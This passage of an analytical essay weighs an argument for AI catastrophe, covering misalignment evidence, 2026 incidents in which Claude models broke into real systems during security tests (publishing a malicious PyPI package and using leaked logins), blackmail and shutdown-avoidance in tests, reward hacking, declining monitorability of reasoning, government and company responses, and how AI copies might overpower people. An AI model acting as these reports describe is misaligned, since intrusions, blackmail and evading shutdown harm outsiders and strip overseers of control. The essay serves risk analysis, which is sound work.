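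Harms also objects that human ratings teach AI to do what the raters approve of. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. This is a serious problem, but it differs from the one in step 4. The slaveholders' AI would harm people because its values matched its makers', and they would have no trouble controlling it.

### How far off can the goals be?

As Grace points out, small differences in values need not be catastrophic. People have different values and mostly manage to live together, although no person is vastly more powerful than everyone else combined.

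The values of present models may already be within the human range. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub 2025) asks whether he would choose Claude 3 Opus or a typical person, judging only by what each would want after knowing more and thinking more clearly. He finds it a close call but would probably pick Claude. However, he remains very worried about future systems.

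Harms thinks that slightly wrong goals become catastrophic when an AI also wants power and its own safety. A fondness for polite phrases does little damage in an AI that finishes its work and stops, but it might do a great deal in one that protects itself and gathers resources to produce more politeness. He expects an AI's first thoughts of taking over to sound kind, for example that it should expand its reach to help all humans and not just one user, so people reading its reasoning might not be alarmed.

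An AI's goals will almost certainly differ from ours to some extent, but that alone doesn't establish step 4. The step also depends on how hard the AI would push for its goals when people objected, so an AI with odd goals that always accepted correction wouldn't satisfy it.

The answer also depends on which conclusion the argument is meant to support. When Harms restated Adelstein's 70% estimate, he counted AIs as aligned if they posed no existential threat, even if they drove 3% of people insane, and Adelstein agreed that the restatement was accurate. But driving 3% of people insane would harm about 240 million. An argument about serious global harm should therefore give step 4 a higher probability, if it uses Adelstein's estimate, than the 30% he leaves for catastrophic misalignment by default.

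### Do the pessimists have any evidence?

Barnett and colleagues' essay, published on the website of the AI company Mechanize, begins by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares offer stories instead of evidence. The chapter with the central argument has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but "effectively zero" empirical research. Meanwhile, millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that weren't in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

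The critics are asking for a theory that would be refuted if its predictions about present systems failed, not for someone to produce a hostile superintelligence. They think Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new observation after the fact, as though their theory had always allowed for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence in their online material. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to kill someone to avoid being shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT began to flatter its users after an update, and some chatbots drove people to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect such behaviors if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviors are all distinctly human and rare.

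That is a good answer to the word "alien", but it does little to refute step 4, which is about whether an AI's goals conflict with ours, however familiar they are. A superintelligence with the motives of an ordinary human blackmailer would still be dangerous. The rarity matters more, although a system that makes billions of decisions could do a lot of harm even if harmful ones were rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. We're right to trust the coworker, but largely because we know from long experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI.

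A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have acceptable or unacceptable goals, and that it passes 99% of safety tests if its goals are acceptable and 90% if they are not.

| Tests passed in a row | Chance of unacceptable goals if such an AI passes 90% of tests | The same chance if it recognises tests and passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
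| 1 | 48% | 50% |
| 20 | 13% | 50% |

The middle column assumes that the tests are independent, in which case a long record of good behavior is strong evidence of acceptable goals, as Barnett and colleagues think. In the last column, such a record is no evidence, because an AI is equally likely to pass whether or not its goals are acceptable. Present AI is probably between these two cases, and closer to the middle column than a superintelligence would be.

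One reply to the demand for evidence is that we can soundly infer an outcome before anyone has observed it, as we can know that a lorry would fall through thin ice without watching it happen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts, and said Yudkowsky had anticipated it years earlier.

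That example works because people know a lot about ice and lorries. Barnett and colleagues would presumably accept it, since they ask only that the theory have some support. We can already test the pessimists' claim that training often produces behavior and motives nobody intended, but we can't yet test their claim that these faults will remain, and will matter, when AI is powerful enough to win. Optimists have the same problem, since nobody has observed a superintelligence that kept the good behavior it learned when it was weaker.

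Barnett and colleagues also deny that engineers will get only one try. They expect AI to spend time at a level of power similar to Microsoft's, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. During that time, people can observe problems and correct them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, then finding and fixing their faults. This reply is strong for faults that show up early, but weaker for an AI that would misbehave only once it was likely to succeed.

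### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

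In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document saying that someone at the target would periodically install a software package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public site where most people get Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. To register an email account, it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free disposable email service and uploaded the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the owner's live database.

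The model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation in several ways:

- It showed the outputs the model had received, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of these to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions.
- It went back to the point just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time.
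- It added a line stating outright that the site was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package there, although 22% of the time it searched for a simulated site to use instead.
- It reminded the model to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when this was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

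The model seems to have had a rule against attacking real systems and a habit of finding reasons why the rule didn't apply. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, was Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

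The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It recognised the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged access. In replays, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice against access, and to zero when the instructions forbade access. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most replays from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but a fault in the testing software prevented this. It then broke into somebody else's machine.

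These incidents raise the probability of step 4. Thorstad would not rob a bank because he cares about other people and the law, but a powerful model's scruples failed to restrain it under fairly ordinary pressure to finish a task. Looking for money and login details to complete an exercise is also a small example of instrumental convergence. However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, so the incidents are stronger evidence of an AI pursuing a goal too recklessly than of one with hostile goals of its own.

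An optimist will point out that the models had false information about their situation, and that plain instructions mostly stopped them. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This doesn't show how often models act this way when they can, because in most of those transcripts the model probably never had the opportunity. A pessimist will answer that people will also give future AI false or unclear information, and that Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't reveal the problem. The configuration error also doesn't explain everything, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

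Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise, which models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and recorded how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had first stated that the situation was simulated, which this time was true.

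Anthropic also placed the newer models in the real incidents, just as the original models were about to do harm, and let each take one turn. When Mythos 5 committed to its upload, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Opus 5 every time. But when the internal research model began attacking systems near its target, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 75% of the time. These results lower the probability of step 4 a little, since the newer models mostly did better, though Opus 5 behaved perfectly in one situation and badly in a similar one.

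Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that leaving some alignment tasks out of training was a likely contributor. These tasks were impossible to complete, and the model was rewarded only for admitting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without. It chose the one without because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Later, Anthropic took a copy from midway through training and trained it with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

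This result makes it more likely that developers can train such faults away. But step 4 is about what they will do, and in this case Anthropic, which is known for its concern with safety, chose the slightly less aligned model because people preferred using it. Anthropic says it won't make this sort of compromise with more powerful models.

A related experiment suggests that flawed training tasks can cause harm well beyond the tasks themselves. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In a simulated exercise, the variant attacked an outside company's systems in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did. This supports Harms's view that AI can learn more from its rewards than developers mean to teach, so it raises the probability of step 4 unless developers remove such tasks.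 An optimist can argue that the ordinary models' results are a sign that developers mostly do remove them.

### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

The best recent evidence for the optimists is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It describes an attempt to stop the kind of behavior Claude Opus 4 had shown when it blackmailed people in tests. In one test, an AI reading company emails learns that an employee is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. Two other tests give the AI a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

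Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three tests. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
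| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to *people* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

The last row is the most surprising because the model had learned only to give thoughtful advice in conversation, yet it behaved better when it faced the dilemma itself. It also did best on a broader test of misaligned behavior. These results depended on the quality of the advice. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

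In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They think the original model was partly imitating the AIs in science fiction. The benefits of this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

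These results lower the probability of step 4. Harms doubted that training could prepare an AI for situations its developers hadn't foreseen, and this training improved behavior in situations quite unlike its examples. An optimist will see this as evidence that AI can learn the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior.

A pessimist could point to other details in the same work. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Anthropic has used the better methods on its released models since Opus 4.5, and the models in the break-ins came later. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods won't stop a model from learning to reward hack if its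 training encourages this. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and still consider aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

AI may speed up this kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to invent and test training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the problems and still worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This lowers the probability of step 4 too, mostly for problems that people already know how to measure. More problems may become measurable, but the most dangerous one, an AI that hides its goals, may be the hardest to measure.

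*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training generalizes and some doesn't. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, and he would have had less reason to complain if the better methods had solved the problem. His assessment therefore raises the probability of step 4 somewhat. An optimist could answer that researchers now know about the problem and have a few methods that avoid it.

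Lindsey also reports that models are becoming harder to judge by their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thoughts, and OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Adelstein had argued that if AI were going to be catastrophically misaligned by default, we should already see it considering a takeover in its written reasoning. Harms replied that such thoughts wouldn't help a model score well in training, so we shouldn't expect to see them yet. Whichever of them was right about 2025, the absence of such thoughts is weaker evidence against misalignment when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

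## Would people notice the danger and stop it in time?

If an AI's written reasoning reveals less and less, people will have to recognise a dangerous AI mainly by what it does. Step 5 is that they fail to stop it in time. To see what stopping it involves, imagine a village below a dam. Somebody has to see the crack, and the engineers have to agree that it is serious. The operators need a way to lower the water, and the farmers who depend on that water have to accept losing it. Stopping a dangerous AI requires much the same:

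1. **A visible sign.** The AI does something alarming while it is still weak enough to stop, and somebody sees it. This fails if the AI hides its goals or nobody is looking.
2. **Agreement on what the sign means.** This fails if half the experts see a hostile AI and the other half see a software fault.
3. **The ability to act.** Somebody must be able to halt the system and others like it. This fails if copies are running in a country or on computers that nobody in charge can reach.
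4. **The will to bear the cost.** Stopping means giving up money, useful products and perhaps a lead over rivals. This fails if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

Step 5 is true if any of these four conditions fails. If each has an 80% chance of being met, given that the ones before it were, people have a 41% chance of succeeding, though a large and obvious disaster would make all four more likely at once. People also have to act before the AI becomes unstoppable. If that takes six months, and people need four months to notice the problem and three to agree about it, they will be too late.

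### The checkpoints argument

Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct two arguments for optimism that often appear in the media. They call one the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
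3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent existential threats from superintelligence by making good decisions at these points.

Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer is "don't build one". Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 whether, if an AI tried to exterminate people, they wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humans, because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips.

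Swoboda and colleagues find premise 3 weak for every checkpoint after somebody has built a superintelligence. Such an AI could make money on financial markets, gain access to weapons by hacking, and keep copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks could also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do great damage. They think the first checkpoint, before that point, is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate. New abilities have often surprised the developers of AI models. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

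These objections to the later checkpoints assume that the AI is already a full superintelligence. There may be an earlier period when an AI is dangerous but people can still switch it off. The length of this period depends on how quickly far more capable AI follows human-level AI. The argument's conclusion is also only that people *can* prevent the threat. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks catastrophe is unavoidable, but step 5 is about whether people will prevent it.

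### The argument from human frailty

The other argument concerns "human frailty", a term that covers ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and similar limits, in groups as well as individuals:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. We have reason to reduce those frailties anyway.
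5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues think premise 5 is poorly supported. People may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter most, and nothing obvious stops them from working on both. They also doubt premise 1, because several groups of researchers could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. A defender can reply that combining the results carelessly is a frailty too, but if every decision that ends badly counts as frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help us decide what to do.

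They add that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. This is the objection that matters most for step 5. Even if disaster requires carelessness, that is reassuring only if we expect people to be careful.

### Would there be a warning shot?

Adelstein estimates a 60% chance that people would shut down a misaligned AI, mainly because he expects a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. He argues that an AI can't go straight from harmless to unstoppable. Before becoming unstoppable, he reasons, it would have broadly the same desires but less power, so it would probably try something terrible and fail. He expects the reaction to resemble the backlash against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster.

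A large number of AIs makes it more likely that at least one will reveal the danger early. Suppose there are a hundred misaligned AIs, and each has a 2% chance of making a hopeless bid for power. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But if all hundred are copies of one model, they may well reason alike, and then the chance could be close to 2%. The AIs that gave themselves away would also tend to be the less capable ones, because a more capable AI with the same goals would have reason to wait.

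Harms accepts that there will be a period when AIs are frightening but can't yet take over, but he doubts that enough people will be frightened enough. He is already alarmed and wants a halt, but he doubts Andreessen will ever support a global ban. He also points out that Chernobyl didn't end nuclear power. Both men are partly right, since Italy closed its nuclear plants after the accident while France kept building them. Stopping AI in only some countries might not be enough, because a superintelligence built in one country could threaten all the others.

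Harms thinks the most likely response to something like an AI-made biological weapon is that governments would shut down civilian AI research and spend heavily on their own projects, racing one another for military advantage. The development of superintelligence would then speed up even though everyone had noticed the danger.

People may also get used to alarming behavior if it increases gradually. Harms recalls that researchers at MIRI used to debate whether a superintelligence could talk its guards into letting it out of a sealed computer. Hardly anyone discusses this now, because companies routinely connect their AIs to the internet. When he asked Adelstein for the smallest incident that would count as a warning shot, Adelstein suggested an AI's first murder, or a long-running criminal enterprise. Harms replied that some AIs already knowingly commit crimes, and he suspected that a cryptocurrency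 scam wouldn't count. If people raise the threshold each time an AI crosses it, they may never all agree to stop.

A warning sign may also go unseen for a long time. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI found out only afterwards that its models had had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. This counts against the first requirement, because the company best placed to notice the problem had missed it. A defender of Adelstein can answer that the break-in then worked as a warning shot should, because it led people to look harder.

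Even a visible incident can be ambiguous. Anthropic first treated break-ins by its own models as closer to operational failures, and took them more seriously only after further tests. In November, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that many people remained sceptical about how fast AI was advancing. Swoboda and his co-authors note that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. A government that waits for experts to agree before acting might therefore wait for years.

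### Why a company might keep going

Competition can prevent a halt even if everyone understands the danger. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind commercially and technically without making the world much safer.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gives illustrative numbers for a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if that company builds superintelligence first, and 60% of the time if a rival does. If the company has an even chance of winning the race, the risk of disaster is 30% if it stays in and 40% if it drops out. The company therefore stays in, and its rivals may do the same because each believes it is the careful one.

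Now suppose that a joint halt would cut the risk to 5%. A company that cared only about safety would then want to stop if it trusted the others to stop too. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, and the term fits better if the companies also care about money, because one that carried on alone could take the others' customers.

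Inspection would help with both problems because it would give companies grounds for trust and expose anyone who cheated. Scher and colleagues therefore make verification central to their proposed agreement between the United States and China. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which would also require proof that the leading companies had slowed down. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

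### What governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 are a partial test of step 5. On 2 June, the US government said in an executive order on AI that it did not intend to require licences for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most powerful models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That would have included some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company quickly suspended access for everyone.

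The models were back by 1 July, and Anthropic had promised to let the government test future ones before release. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and then the government cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress objects in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration did all this in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

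These events are good evidence that a government can intervene, since one took two of the world's leading AI models off the market almost at once, using powers it already had. The AI Futures Project thinks the same government could also, with little preparation, make American companies slow down their development. But restricting who may use a finished model is easier than checking what a company trains in private. The administration's later framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. A lobbyist told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

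The evidence about willingness to act is weaker. Officials were worried that hostile users would get around the models' safeguards, so the episode provides little evidence of how they would respond to an AI with dangerous goals of its own. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary", because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold, and notes that the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic. We can't predict from this case which sign would trigger the next shutdown.

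By late September, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems. The White House responded with an accord that six AI companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help with the first two requirements.

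### What the companies did

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

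In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, will now start in January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

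Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to calculate how long the measures would delay superintelligence (ASI). The waiting periods in the table apply to every new model.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
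| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

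The six-week delay gains so little time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, but the effect is limited because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimates also cover only when capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if the delay hardly changes that date.

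Some readers doubted that the delay was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. So they disagree about how much to sacrifice for safety, as well as about how long alignment will take.

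One reading of this record is that companies and the government saw AI models break into real systems and responded with measures that might delay the danger by days or weeks. The other is that the break-ins did limited damage, so a limited response was reasonable, and that willingness to act is growing. No leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023, but two of them delayed training for safety reasons in 2026. Both readings are fair, because nobody has yet faced a warning that would justify giving up a lead for years. Someone who expects very fast progress should treat the small response as a reason to give step 5 a fairly high probability, while someone who expects the change to take decades can treat 2026 as early practice.

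### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about step 5 can affect whether it comes true, because step 5 concerns people who may read the forecast and act on it. Similarly, a forecast of heavy traffic can be wrong because drivers heard it and took another road. This is also true of the other steps, but to a lesser degree. For example, a pessimistic forecast about training might lead developers to train their models more carefully.

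These forecasts do reach people with power. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, though this doesn't show that the forecast changed any policy.

Suppose the chance of harm is 60% if nobody is worried, and each percentage point in a published forecast makes people cautious enough to lower that chance by half a point.

| Published chance of harm | Actual chance after people react |
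|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |

Only a forecast of 40% turns out to be accurate. The forecast of 10% is far too low because it makes people careless, and the forecast of 60% is too high because it prompts people to reduce the risk. In some cases no forecast can be accurate. Suppose the risk is 60% unless people act, acting cuts it to 10%, and people act only if the published forecast is at least 50%. Then the risk will be 10% if the forecast is 50% or more, and 60% if the forecast is lower.

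A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Governments that expect superintelligence to arrive soon and to determine who wins wars may race to build it, as Harms fears they would after a warning shot.

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by stating what they assume people will do. Lifland and colleagues, for example, made their forecast for 2027 conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments read the forecast and impose a slowdown, that won't make the forecast wrong. Harms likewise describes his view as "conditional doom" combined with "conditional hope", and objects to people giving a low estimate of the risk because we might stop.

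His objection applies to Adelstein's calculation. The 2.6% chance of catastrophe takes into account a 60% chance that people catch a dangerous AI and shut it down. Leaving that out gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 6.5%. The lower figure suits someone who only wants to know what will happen. A government deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown should start from the higher one, because the lower one is based on the assumption that governments will probably do what is needed.

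## Could AI overcome human resistance, and is that the only route to global harm?

Step 6 is that an AI nobody stopped could overcome whatever resistance people put up and do lasting global harm. Governments need to prepare for a shutdown only if such an AI could do great damage. If the first five steps have happened, the AI is far more capable than people, has goals that conflict with ours and is still running. Some sceptics think it would still lose, because intelligence is only a small part of what makes anyone powerful.

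### Is intelligence the same as power?

Alexander Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, imagined sending a hundred of the world's best scientists and military strategists back in time to fight the Roman Empire. He thought they would lose, even with a machine gun each, once the Romans adapted and the ammunition ran out. They would know how a modern army works but couldn't supply one, since it takes a whole civilisation to make even a smartphone. He thought an AI would face the same problem, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and it couldn't secretly build another Intel within a few years. He also argued that an AI couldn't develop new technology by thinking alone, because many discoveries depend on experiments, so even a Babylonian mathematician running on a supercomputer would not quickly arrive at modern physics.

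One commenter replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards", presumably thinking of the conquest of Mexico. Another pointed out that gunpowder needs only saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur, and that the Romans certainly had the last two. The Spanish example supports both sides of the argument. Hernán Cortés brought only a few hundred men, but he had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of his enemies. His weapons and cunning explain only part of his victory, though his cunning helped him find those allies.

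Kruel's example also differs from the case of AI because his time travellers had to leave their factories behind, whereas people would build an AI inside the civilisation it depended on. It would have to gain control of factories, which is hard, but it wouldn't have to start from iron ore.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, uses animals to make a similar case. If Stephen Hawking's cat didn't want to get into its carrier, Hawking couldn't make it, however well he understood cats. Albert Einstein could have tried to force a cat in, but then his intelligence wouldn't have helped. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks tried to kill the emus that were troubling farmers, but failed because the emus scattered. Cegłowski adds that an AI would start as a program on a server, so it would have to talk people into doing what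 it wanted.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that an AI could get its way just by talking. A program with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and hire staff, so an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could pay somebody to put it there. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and respond to offers and threats. MIRI also addresses the need for experience, calculating that a machine trained on one year of records from Britain's National Health Service would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years' experience as a doctor. Such records help only where somebody has already made the observations, so this only partly answers Kruel's point about experiments.

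As for the emus, MIRI thinks repeated contests favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now we have traps, poison and birth control. Rats are an awkward example, because we can clear them out of almost any building we care about but there are still plenty of them. MIRI's mosquito example is better. Scientists have developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who pass it on in turn, until there may be too few females to keep the species going. This suggests that even a small, widespread animal can be vulnerable to people who know enough biology.

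The break-in by Claude Mythos 5 is some evidence for both sides. The model needed only an internet connection, although its lack of a phone number and money slowed it down. A more capable AI, or one with a human accomplice, would solve both problems more easily.

### A society of copies

Grace gives a more careful version of the sceptics' case, arguing that people owe their power mostly to society. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced Bob's comforts, but very little of it was his own. Even within one society, she notes, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, social standing and other people's trust also bring power, and an AI might have little of any of them. Its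 owners would probably keep whatever it earned.

Grace also argues that an AI should be compared with a whole society rather than with one person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than all of us together.

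This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone genius machine, but anyone with enough chips can run many copies of an AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of merely human ability could win through numbers alone. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

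The copies could earn money and buy more chips. To avoid being switched off, they might recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities might not realise that the copies were using the property.

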